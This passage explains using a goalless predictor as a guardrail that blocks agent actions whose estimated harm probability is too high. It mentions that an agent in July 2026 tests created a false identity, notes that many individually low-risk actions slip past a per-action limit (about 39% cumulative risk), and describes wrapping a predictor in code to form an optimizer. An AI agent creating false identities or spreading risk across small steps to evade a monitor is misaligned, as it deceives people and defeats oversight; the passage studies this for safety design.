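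The proposed uses include supervising agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate was too high. In the July 2026 tests, such a guardrail might have stopped an agent from creating a false identity. The guardrail would have to check sequences of actions as well as single ones. If the limit is 1% and an agent takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 0.5% risk, every action passes, but the chance of at least one harmful result is about 39%.

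A predictor without a goal can also become part of a system that has one. Someone could write a short program that lists 1,000 possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to increase a company's profits, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. The predictor would still only make predictions, but the combined system would be an outcome-directed optimizer, with its objective in the few lines of code that choose the action.
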